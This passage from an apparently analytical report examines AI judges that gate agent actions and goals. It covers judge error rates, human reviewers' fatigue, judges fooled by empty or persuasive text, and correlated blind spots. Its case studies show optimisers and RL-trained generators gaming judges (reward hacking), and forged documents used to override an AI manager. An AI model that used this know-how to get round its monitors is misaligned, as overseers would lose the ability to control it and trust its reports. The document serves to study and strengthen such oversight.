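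All these rates depend on someone's judgment of which actions were bad, and people disagree about that. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of annotators labelled 160 complete agent runs as safe or unsafe and agreed on 80% of them. The judge, GPT-5.4, agreed with individual annotators almost as often, 78.1% of the time. When both annotators gave the same label, the judge matched it in 85.2% of runs. Some of a judge's measured errors on borderline cases are therefore disagreements that people would also have with each other.

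### People answering the same prompts

A judge that misses 17% of dangerous actions may still do better than the person it replaces. For its August 2026 comparison, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

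The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers blocked only 6 that auto mode approved. They blocked the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it came early in a session, but only about 5% of the time once they had answered 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate stayed the same throughout.

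In the head-to-head comparison, adding the same people as a second check would have helped little. Auto mode approved 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught 6 of those, or 5%. Together they would have blocked 943 commands, raising the block rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' errors had been independent of Auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that Auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people too.

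This design is good evidence about what happens when a gate repeatedly interrupts people during other work. The sample is large, the testers did not know what to look for, and the testers and the judge assessed the same commands. It does not show how well a careful reviewer could do, because the testers had no code of their own to protect and did not think their job was to catch dangerous commands. The commands were also blatant, so 89% is not the rate to expect on ambiguous ones. Anthropic does not report false rejections from the same sessions, and a judge can catch more dangerous commands by blocking more commands overall. The company was also testing its own product, although the gap is far too large for small choices in the set-up to explain.

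Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

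People do better when reviewing is their main task and they have enough information. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user had said to send an auditor only summary totals, but the file the agent asked to send contained the raw invoices. Volunteers who saw a short description of the next step approved 55.0% of the bad requests. Those who saw the user's instructions and a full log of earlier steps approved 32.5%. Those who saw the same facts rearranged to show the combined consequence approved 24.2%. The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance.

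The rearranged facts raised the median decision time from 16 seconds with the short description to 33, and lowered approvals of legitimate requests from 91.7% to 85.8%. The best-informed volunteers still approved about a quarter of the bad requests, in a test where half the requests were bad. Anthropic warned in March that replacing careful manual approval with auto mode is arguably a step backwards. That may be true for experts who know their own systems, but Hossain and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume it is true for people in general.

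Escalation has the same weakness, because even when a judge refers every bad action to a person, the person may approve it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank records or posting publicly about a trip. People who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of the overreaching ones. In another group, a model handled the routine actions and escalated the doubtful ones. It escalated all seven overreaching actions, and people then approved 46.1% of them. Some of these approvals were reasonable, since most people were happy for the assistant to phone the airport and confirm a flight. Without that action, the approval rate was 32% for people who decided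 on every action and 40% for those who saw only the escalated ones.

People are even less likely to notice a problem when nothing directs their attention to it. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people tasks such as choosing a job candidate with the help of an agent that the researchers had secretly set up to work against them. Only 8.6% noticed that something was wrong.

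### Plans, prompts and goals

Interviews and a survey in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest one reason why Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission prompts. Software practitioners watch an agent more closely when a task feels risky, and less closely when they trust the agent or are tired or short of time. A plan comes before the work begins and covers many decisions, so it is more clearly worth reading than one more command after dozens of others.

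A goal has the same advantages, so human attention is better used on goals than on individual commands. But none of these studies tested whether people catch dangerous plans planted among ordinary ones, so there is no catch rate for plans to compare with the 13.6% for commands.

The advantage may also disappear at high volume. At two minutes per proposal, a reviewer would finish 50 in less than two hours, and by 50 prompts the testers were blocking only one dangerous command in twenty. Someone who reads goals all day may begin to treat them like permission prompts. The plan figure supports showing people a few goals more than it supports showing them every one.

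### What the rates would mean for 10,000 proposals

Suppose a goal generator makes 10,000 proposals a week and 1% of them are bad. Suppose also that the gate approves 17% of bad proposals and rejects 0.4% of harmless ones, which are auto mode's published error rates. Those rates come from a gate on coding actions, and nobody has measured them for goals. The gate would approve 17 of the 100 bad proposals and about 9,860 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so about one approval in 581 would be bad. Over a year, nearly 900 bad goals would get through.

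In general, if $b$ is the base rate, $m$ the false-approval rate and $r$ the false-rejection rate, the share of approved proposals that are bad is

$$q = \frac{b\,m}{b\,m + (1-b)(1-r)}.$$

When $b$ and $r$ are small, $q$ is close to $b \times m$, so halving the base rate lowers $q$ about as much as halving the judge's false-approval rate.

| Base rate | Bad proposals | Bad proposals approved | All approvals | Bad share of approvals |
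|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | about 2 | 9,952 | 0.017% |
| 1% | 100 | 17 | 9,877 | 0.17% |
| 5% | 500 | 85 | 9,547 | 0.89% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 340 | 8,308 | 4.1% |

The judge's error rates are just as uncertain. If 1% of proposals are bad, the interval from Anthropic's 52 cases implies about 9 to 30 bad approvals. AutoRT's filter, which did screen proposed goals, wrongly approved 45% of bad proposals and wrongly rejected 12% of good ones. At those rates, 45 bad proposals would get through, and about 0.5% of approvals would be bad.

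At the rates Ji and colleagues measured on the actions that reached the judge, the gate would approve 70 bad proposals and block about 3,160 harmless ones. Bad proposals would make up 1.03% of approvals, a slightly higher share than with no gate. A gate lowers that share only if it approves bad proposals less often than harmless ones ($m < 1-r$), and in that test the judge approved bad actions slightly more often.

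The base rate can also change quickly. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with a benchmark of harmless tasks, like the one in *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), that counts how often agents do things nobody requested. It reports that removing one explicit statement of what the agent was allowed to do raised Claude Code's rate from 0.0% to 17.1%. That figure counts runs rather than proposals, and its closeness to the judge's 17% is a coincidence. If a goal generator's base rate also rose to 17.1%, the same gate would approve about 291 bad proposals out of every 10,000 proposals, and 3.4% of its approvals would be bad.

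## How a judge can be exploited without any training

The error rates so far come from tests that did not favour proposals the judge was likely to misread. But a judge tends to be wrong about the same kinds of text each time, so a generator can get bad goals approved without any training, either because it happens to write that kind of text or because it keeps proposing goals until one passes.

### Good form without substance

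Some judges approve text with almost nothing in it. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, each judge received a problem, the correct answer and a submission, and had to decide whether the submission was right. The submissions were ten near-empty responses with no solution. Averaged over five sets of problems, Llama 3 70B accepted them 81% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B 67%. Qwen2.5-72B's weakness did not show in its judgments of ordinary answers, which agreed closely with people's (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

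The leading proprietary judges did better, but unevenly. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of near-empty responses to general questions and 28% of near-empty responses to competition maths problems. Extra reasoning did not reliably lower the acceptance rate. When the judges reasoned step by step and took a majority of five verdicts, Qwen2.5-72B's rate fell to 51%, but the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 13% to 40%.

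Removing the problem from the prompt helped much more in maths, cutting Qwen2.5-72B's false approvals on one set from 79% to 3%. This may be because a judge that sees the problem works out its own solution, finds that it matches the correct answer, and approves the submission by mistake. An empty goal would do no harm because the agent would have nothing to carry out, but a vague goal could if the judge fills in the details and approves a more sensible goal than the one the agent will pursue.

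Judges make subtler errors of this kind on real work. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of using language-model judges on contracts, compliance documents and code. One judge gave a software package 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional naming. A human expert gave it 1, because the package never released the memory it used and would crash under sustained load. Another package contained working passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge described this error handling as defensive and gave the package 4. Telling the judge to read more carefully would not have helped, because it had already found the defect and counted it as a strength.

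In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o marked AI-written answers to a Polish legal exam. Its marks for style and language were close to the human examiners', but it gave higher marks than they did for legal content and overlooked many of the weaknesses they had listed.

Length can also mislead a judge. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges could distinguish agents that had finished a task from agents that had only reported success. On one benchmark, the best set-up scored 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges treated long, complicated sequences of actions as evidence that the work was done, even if none of the actions had changed anything. Giving the strongest judge the full task specification did not help. A goal gate that asks for a list of steps and tools may have the same weakness, because a long plan can seem thorough whether or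 not its steps are safe.

### Mistakes that the judge and the generator share

A generator may propose a harmful goal because it has overlooked a consequence. A judge that runs on the same model, or a similar one, is then likely to overlook it too.

Different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas random choices would match 33% of the time. The overlap was larger between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the judge overrated models weaker than itself because it counted their shared mistakes as correct. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines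 AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy.

Objective criteria do not remove this bias. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges whether programs would pass particular tests, then ran the tests to check the answers. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own program as one from an unrelated model. This is what one would expect if it missed the same bug when writing a program and when judging it. These errors were rare, since GPT-5 was right 97% of the time overall. GPT-5 was also an extreme case, and the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8.

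A judge can also favour its own model's work without knowing who wrote it. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight current models answer 620 medical questions, and then had each model rank all eight answers with the names hidden. For an answer written by model $j$, they calculated

$$D = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k\neq j} r_k - r_j,$$

where $r_k$ is the rank that judge $k$ gave it and first place is 1. All the judges rank the same answer, so its quality cancels out, and a positive $D$ means that its own model ranked it higher than the others did. The average was 1.22 places, and all eight judges favoured their own answers. Revealing the names slightly reduced the bias, which suggests that the cause is shared style or shared beliefs more than loyalty to a name.

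Self-preference probably has a smaller effect on a gate, because a gate usually judges one proposal at a time. Pombal and colleagues found much less self-preference when judges assessed outputs individually than when they compared them. Self-preference also varies by model. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), a system that generates research proposals, Qwen3.6-27B showed negligible preference for proposals from its own model family.

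Using a judge from another company should reduce self-preference, but it does much less about shared blind spots. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation $\bar\rho$, the amount of independent evidence they provide is roughly that of

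$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

judges. For these three, the result is about 1.4. A panel of ten judges built from small open models had a correlation of only 0.21 and was worth about 3.5.

The frontier judges' errors correlated only weakly with those of the small open models (0.07), but the small models were far less accurate. On a second set of examples, about the safety of responses, the three frontier judges averaged only 71% accuracy and their error correlation was 0.60. Judging safety is closer to a gate's job than judging general quality, and these results give little reason to treat three approvals as three separate checks.

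A different type of judge may fail on the same cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with Jev, the fast scoring model used in LEASH. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even at high reasoning effort. The comparison could not establish whether the cause was shared training data, overly literal reading or unclear marking conventions.

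### Plans described in acceptable words

A generator can also describe a harmful goal in words that sound harmless. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because an agent that has misunderstood its task will describe the task as it understands it.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) measured how much an agent's account of its work can sway a judge. When the researchers replaced the account with an invented report of progress, false approvals rose by 20 to 30 percentage points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. Merely making the agent sound more competent added 5 to 10 points. Two newer judges, o4-mini and GPT-5 mini, were harder to mislead because they relied more on the visual evidence, but a judge of goals has less evidence to check an account against.

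In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's office. In the second phase, Anthropic gave it an AI manager whose approval it needed for financial decisions. The manager denied over a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89% of the total. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items halved, but the manager approved more expensive kinds of leniency. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of those cost the shop the whole price of the item. Some of the approvals were presumably reasonable, so 89% is not a false-approval rate.

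The manager also backed an illegal contract. An employee asked the shop to agree now on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. The manager called the idea brilliant and drafted terms under which the two sides would settle any difference from the market price. Nothing in the request sounded illegal, and neither agent noticed that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. The manager cancelled the plan only after another employee pointed this out. Anthropic says the manager shared many of the shop agent's blind spots, which it thinks makes sense because both ran on the same underlying model.

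Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* had more success with forged documents, according to the account that To Vima republished. The manager had stopped a giveaway that an earlier version of the shop agent had begun. A reporter then showed the shop agent fake board papers suspending the manager's authority and all for-profit sales. The shop agent relayed this to the manager, which accepted it after some discussion, and everything became free again. The gate failed because its only information about the board came from the agent it was supposed to control. These cases illustrate how a gate can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because people in both trials were deliberately trying to fool the agents and the models date from 2025.

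*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-5 write papers about experiments that never took place and present the results persuasively. Three OpenAI models reviewed the papers, with a pass mark based on real conference submissions. The share of fake papers that passed depended on the presentation style and reached up to 82%. The reviewers often raised concerns about a paper's integrity and still gave it an accepting score, so a gate that used only the score would have approved papers its judge had flagged. The generator had no information about the reviewers and received no feedback from them, so the 82% was reached without any optimisation pressure.

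The organisers of Agents4Science, a conference for AI-written papers, limited the authority of AI reviewers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) reports that three models from different companies scored the submissions, and the 79 papers with a high enough average went on to human experts. People then chose which papers to accept. The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.48, so they often disagreed about which papers were good.

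Research ideas resemble goals more than finished papers do, because nobody has done the work yet. For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 6,749 scientists to rate ideas that AI models had generated from the scientists' own papers. Three AI judges then rated the ideas by the same rubric. No judge's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any measure, including feasibility and likelihood of being true. The judges' scores were mostly in the upper middle of the scale, and encouraging extreme scores barely spread them out. With scores this clustered, a small change in a gate's approval threshold could switch it from approving nearly everything to rejecting nearly everything.

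The results in *IdeaScientist* are more encouraging. Two experts scored 50 research proposals, and their scores correlated at 0.56. The three best AI judges' scores correlated at 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average. Those judges were newer than the ones Bao and colleagues tested, and the proposals may have differed more obviously in quality because they came from nine systems. Current judges may therefore be about as good as a second expert at rating a proposal's quality. Neither study assessed whether proposals were harmful.

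Agreement with experts is also a limited standard, because even a judge that matched their opinions perfectly would share their difficulty in predicting results from a description. *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, in which people carried out research ideas and reviewers assessed the results, found large gaps between how good AI-written ideas looked on paper and how well they turned out.

### What repeated attempts add

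By retrying, a generator can benefit from a judge's weaknesses without knowing what they are. If the attempts are independent and each passes with probability $m$, the chance that at least one of $k$ passes is

$$1-(1-m)^k.$$

At the 17% rate that Anthropic measured for auto mode, this is 43% for three attempts and 98% for twenty.

Those figures are too high for a generator that keeps rewording the same goal, since a judge that recognised the danger once will probably recognise it again. Suppose each bad goal has its own chance $M$ of approval, which stays the same however the generator words it, and that $M$ averages 17% over all bad goals. The chance of at least one approval is then

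$$1-\mathbb{E}\big[(1-M)^k\big],$$

which is never higher than the figure for independent attempts. At one extreme, the judge always approves 17% of bad goals and always rejects the rest, so retrying achieves nothing. The middle row of the table assumes that $M$ follows a beta distribution, chosen so that two verdicts on the same goal have a correlation of 0.5.

| Correlation between verdicts on the same goal | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 20 attempts |
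|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 17% | 43% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 28% | 47% |
| 1 (always the same) | 17% | 17% | 17% |

The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, but even at that level twenty attempts nearly triple the chance of approval. A generator can get closer to the top row by proposing a different bad goal each time instead of rewording one. At 10,000 proposals a week, this could happen without deliberate retrying. The bad goals that pass will mostly be kinds the judge misreads, so sending them through the same judge again would catch fewer than its overall error rate suggests.

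If the judge gives reasons for a rejection, the chance of approval can rise above what the top row shows, because each new attempt can respond to the last objection. If the chances of approval on three successive attempts were 17%, 30% and 50%, at least one would pass 71% of the time. Reasons are useful when they lead the generator to remove the danger, but harmful when it removes only the words the judge objected to, and the judge may not be able to tell which it has done.

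Wahi recognised this risk in a system where one model proposed changes to an agent's instructions and a judge approved or rejected them. The proposing model had up to three attempts and retained the judge's earlier objections. A change that passed on the third attempt might have been better or only better suited to that judge. A cap on retries, like auto mode's limit on rejections, reduces this problem but does not remove it.

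### Optimisers that improved the score and not the work

In Wahi's other cases, a language model repeatedly rewrote another model's instructions, and the system kept whichever version scored best. Nobody retrained the models, so all the optimisation pressure came from proposing, scoring and selecting instructions.

In one early prototype, the optimiser was supposed to make a judge's ratings of code agree better with those of human experts. It replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder. Without criteria, the judge wrote prose with no ratings, and the surrounding software recorded a default score of 3 out of 5 for everything. A constant 3 was closer to the experts' scores than the original judge's many 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points. The system chose the version without a rubric, and only a human audit caught the problem. The error handling was as much at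 fault as the judge. A gate that treated a missing verdict as approval would have a similar weakness.

In another case, the judge checked whether an agent's explanations matched those of human reviewers. The optimiser made the agent fill every explanation with the judge's preferred terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects. The equivalent for a goal gate would be a generator that learned to mention backups and user consent in every proposal without changing what it planned to do.

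Errors in the reference answers did similar damage. A software bug had labelled some contracts as compliant when they lacked required tax clauses, so the agent lost marks for correctly reporting the omission. The optimiser responded by deleting the tax rules from the agent's instructions. A wrong label used once would have produced one wrong mark, but optimising against it repeatedly made the agent worse.

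The closest parallel to a goal gate is the judge that reviewed proposed changes before they took effect. Like a judge of goals, it read a description of a change and could not observe the result. Over roughly fifty rounds, it approved six changes that made the agent perform worse, one of which cut the pass rate on a set of tests from 88.9% to 33.3%. The system detected these failures by rerunning the tests and reversed the changes. Reversal may not be possible for an approved goal that involves deleting data or sending messages. Wahi concluded that fixed mechanical checks should be able to overrule the judge.

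These observations come from one engineer's systems, all using a single model family. Most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases, and each pass rate came from a single run. The observations are good evidence that selection alone can find a judge's weaknesses, but they give little idea of how often it will.

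## What happens when a generator is trained on the judge's verdicts

Selection in Wahi's systems changed only the instructions, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model itself, making whatever the judge approves more likely in later outputs. A developer might train a goal generator this way so that it proposes fewer goals that the gate would reject. Training the generator on records of completed work could have the same effect unintentionally, because those records contain only approved goals.

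Most of the evidence comes from judges that grade answers to maths problems, where a program can check which approvals were mistakes.

### How approvals become habits

A common training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of outputs for the same prompt, often eight, and the judge scores each one. The training program then calculates each output's *advantage*, which is how far its score $s_i$ lies above or below the group's mean, in standard deviations:

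$$A_i = \frac{s_i - \text{mean}(s)}{\text{std}(s)}.$$

Training adjusts the generator so that outputs with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage become less likely. The adjusted generator then writes the next group of outputs, and the cycle repeats hundreds of times.

If the judge approves one output in a group of eight, that output has an advantage of about 2.5 and the other seven have about −0.35 each. If it approves seven, each of those seven has an advantage of only 0.35. If it approves all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. A single approval therefore has the largest effect on training when approvals are rare, whether or not it is correct. A false approval also makes similar outputs more common, which gives the judge more chances to approve them.

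### Which flaw a model exploits first

A judge may have many flaws, but a model can learn to exploit one only if it sometimes produces the kind of output that the judge misreads. Lyu and colleagues combine the two conditions in a measure called *exposure*,

$$r = \hat p \times m,$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of the model's outputs that are of that kind (its *propensity*) and $m$ is the judge's false-approval rate for them. With $N$ outputs per training step, the judge rewards about $N r$ of them by mistake at each step.

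The researchers tested this on fourteen kinds of worthless answer to maths problems, such as stray symbols and bare claims to be correct. Their model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced such answers only 19 times in 174,760 attempts, too rarely for training to reinforce them. So they first fine-tuned it on examples that included each kind at a rate of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4%, and rotated which kinds had which rate between runs. They then trained it for 300 steps, with eight answers to each of 32 problems per step and the judge's verdict as the only reward.

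In 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges in total, the model began to exploit the judge. The first flaw it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-approval rate in only 6 and the highest propensity in only 2. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted just two kinds of worthless answer, chosen so that one had the higher exposure and the other had either the higher propensity or the higher false-approval rate. They recorded their predictions before training, and those based on exposure were correct in all six runs.

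A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the generator would exploit it. The generator exploited one judge in all three runs on hard problems, even though that judge graded ordinary answers with 97.9% accuracy. The model it was fine-tuned from was 93.3% accurate, but the generator exploited that model in only one of three runs. Fine-tuning had improved the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers but also made it much more willing to accept some worthless ones. A goal gate's error rate on ordinary proposals could mislead its developers in the same way.

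All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the model had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts, and none occurred in the 12 runs on easy problems. Early in training, the judges that the model exploited approved about a fifth of its answers to hard problems and about two thirds of its answers to easy ones, so a false approval on a hard problem carried about 2.6 times the advantage of one on an easy problem. Some flaws on easy problems had an exposure as high as 9.4 approvals per step and still did not spread.

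A flaw also has to beat the average. If the judge approves a share $q$ of all outputs, the expected advantage of an output with the flaw is roughly

$$\frac{m-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}},$$

which is negative if the judge approves the flaw less often than it approves everything else.

### What exposure would mean for goals

Suppose a goal generator makes 256 proposals per training step, and the judge approves a certain kind of bad goal 60% of the time. If 0.5% of the proposals are of that kind, the judge approves 0.77 of them per step, and if 2% are, it approves 3.1. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, the lowest exposure at which a model exploited a flaw was 1.92 approvals per step. By that standard, the generator would exploit the judge's flaw at 2% but not at 0.5%.

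That threshold may not hold elsewhere, partly because it depends on how long training lasts. The step at which exploitation began was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. Lyu and colleagues fitted a curve that puts the start at about step 90 for 3.1 approvals per step and about step 370 for 0.77. Their runs stopped at step 300, so the generator might exploit the weaker flaw too in a longer run. The number of approvals per step also depends on the number of proposals per step, which a developer can change without altering the generator or the judge. The threshold also comes from one small model answering maths problems.

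The average approval rate matters at least as much. Suppose the judge approves a flawed goal 60% of the time. If it approves 20% of all proposals, that goal's expected advantage is +1, and training encourages it. If it approves 90%, the expected advantage is −1, and training discourages it. Most of the gates described so far approve nearly all harmless proposals, so a generator rewarded only for approval would probably learn to avoid the bad goals that its judge often catches. Training would not discourage the bad goals that the judge always approves.

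But a developer is unlikely to reward approval alone, because a generator could then keep proposing a trivial goal such as slicing potatoes. If the reward also requires goals to be new or ambitious, fewer proposals will earn it, and a flaw in the judge that gets ambitious-sounding goals approved becomes more valuable to the generator. Training would then resemble the hard problems more than the easy ones.

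### Blocked flaws and later ones

Blocking one flaw did not protect the judge for long. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs, always rejecting one kind of worthless answer in each. In two runs, they blocked the kind that the judge approved most often, but the model had been exploiting a different flaw and did so again. In the other two, they blocked the flaw that the model had exploited first, and it began exploiting another only 10 and 20 training steps later than in the original runs. Exposure correctly predicted the first flaw in three of the four runs. In the fourth, the judge approved 30% of answers of the predicted kind and 26% of the model's answers overall, so the predicted kind had almost no advantage.

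In six runs, a second flaw spread after the first, and the judge always approved the second more often. In three of these runs, the second flaw had replaced the first by the end, although its exposure before training was only 0.89 to 1.46 approvals per step. Once most outputs share a flaw that the judge approves, say, 60% of the time, the average approval rate is close to 60%, and only a flaw with a higher rate can become more common. A developer who measures exposure before training can therefore predict which known flaw will spread first, but would have to measure it again during training to predict the next.

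### Answers that sound right

Lyu and colleagues found no exploitation in the three runs where they planted nothing. This is reassuring about stray symbols, but models often make ordinary mistakes without anyone planting them. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school-level word problems. The judges saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer. The acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings of model and judge for which Wang recorded it. Across all 12 pairings, accuracy on new problems improved by at most 4 percentage points, and in several it collapsed.

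The table shows results for the smaller model. It gives acceptance and accuracy on new problems before training and after 150 steps. The last column compares the start of training with steps 101 to 150 on the training problems.

| Judge | Answers accepted | Answers correct | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 45% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 27% → 86% |
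| Qwen2.5, 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 16% → 47% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 28% → 76% |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 27% → 89% |

Most of the wrongly approved solutions that Wang read were fluent but had a wrong plan or an arithmetic error. The strongest judge accepted one in which the model correctly calculated that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then added these up to 31 instead of 41.

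The frequency of false approvals helps explain why these mistakes did not have to be planted. At the start of training, the smaller model got about three quarters of its problems wrong, and the 3B judge accepted about 27% of its wrong answers. That is about 13 false approvals among the 64 answers in each step. The comparison with Lyu and colleagues' threshold is loose, because "wrong answers" is a much broader category than any of their fourteen kinds. Still, it suggests that the bad goals most likely to spread are sensible-sounding ones that a judge approves through ordinary misjudgment.

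Wang also trained both models with rewards based on the correct answers instead of a judge's verdicts. The larger model improved by 5.4 percentage points, so the judges caused its failure to improve under them. The smaller model did not measurably improve, so it might not have improved under a perfect judge either. But it kept its original accuracy, so the weakest Qwen judge probably caused its fall from 33% to 9%.

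Anyone watching only the training problems could have missed this, because accuracy on them rose at first in 11 of the 12 pairings. Wang checked four of the rises and found that the model was mostly giving its usual answer more consistently, not solving more problems.

Stronger judges were harder to fool. Wang measured the rise in false approvals by steps 101 to 150 as a share of the largest rise possible. For the smaller generator, this share was 97% with the 1.5B Qwen judge, 82% with the 3B and 37% with the 7B. Size was less informative across model families, since the share was 67% with the 8B Llama judge and 85% with the 7B OLMo judge. Across all 12 pairings of generator and judge, judges that were better at distinguishing right from wrong answers before training tended to be fooled less (correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14).

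This seems to contradict Lyu and colleagues' finding that accuracy is a poor guide only because the two studies measured different flaws. Wang's models exploited ordinary wrong answers, which an accuracy test contains, while Lyu and colleagues' model exploited strange answers that such a test leaves out. An accuracy test for a goal gate would therefore have to include the kinds of bad goal that the gate's generator produces, even those that appear only during training.

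In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) found the same pattern when a model learned from its own verdicts. Over two rounds of training on school-level maths, the share of its answers that the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou also had three judges from different model families grade the answers, and counted only unanimous approvals. The panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards, although the model had never trained against two of the three judges.

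Zhou also derives a limit on how far approval can outrun accuracy. If a share $a$ of outputs are correct, and the judge wrongly approves a share $m$ of the bad ones and wrongly rejects a share $f$ of the good ones, then

$$\text{approval rate} - a = (1-a)\,m - a f \le 1-a.$$

At accuracy $a$, the gap can be at most $1-a$. Zhou's model was 20% accurate, which allowed a gap of up to 80 percentage points, and Zhou observed 74. The accuracy was this low because Zhou had the model answer without writing out its reasoning. When the model reasoned first, it got 84% right and the gap was only 9 points. For a goal generator, $1-a$ is the base rate of bad proposals, so a generator that rarely proposes anything bad can gain little by fooling its judge. But training can raise that base rate, and the limit with it, as it did when the smaller model's accuracy collapsed under Wang's weaker judges.

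### Whether the generator's own ability matters

Researchers disagree about whether exploitation depends on the judge's ability alone or on how the judge compares with the model it is grading. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind argue that exploitation gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on difficult maths problems, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The model started slightly worse at maths than the judge but soon overtook it. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at about 73%, compared with 77% when it trained on correct answers, and then fell while its reward kept rising. With a weaker judge, exploitation came sooner.

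But a weaker judge is both further behind the model and worse at judging, so that result fits either explanation. Wang tried to separate the two explanations by comparing a 0.5B model under a 3B judge with a 1.5B model under a 7B judge. The 3B judge was six times the size of its model, and the 7B judge only about five times. If the gap determined how fast false approvals increased, the 3B judge should have lasted at least as long. But its model had used up half of the room for extra false approvals after about 26 steps, compared with about 90 for the 7B judge's model. A second comparison also counted against the gap explanation.

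Twelve pairings were too few to separate the two explanations statistically. In 11 of them, the judge was also at least as large as the model it graded. The exception was a 0.6B judge that could solve the problems about as well as the 1.5B model it graded, so that pairing was not a clear test of a weaker judge. Wang's results therefore cast doubt on the gap explanation only for judges that are ahead of the model. They do not contradict Kenton and colleagues, whose judge soon fell behind.

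It is unclear whether a judge's resistance to exploitation depends only on its own ability or on the gap between its ability and the generator's. If the gap matters, the same judge may become easier to exploit each time the generator improves, even though its scores on a fixed test stay the same. Otherwise, a good judge can stay in place as the generator improves. Until this is settled, it is safer to assume that a better generator needs a better judge.

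### Judges that reason before they score

One apparent solution is to use a judge that reasons before giving a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this on general requests, such as writing an essay, where no program can check the answer. Using a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard, they trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, used those judges to train other models, and had the large model score those models' responses.

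When judges gave a score immediately, the trained models usually earned top marks from their own judge while their scores from the large model fell. Larger judges delayed this but did not prevent it. When judges reasoned before scoring, the trained models' scores from the large model rose too, which looked like real improvement.

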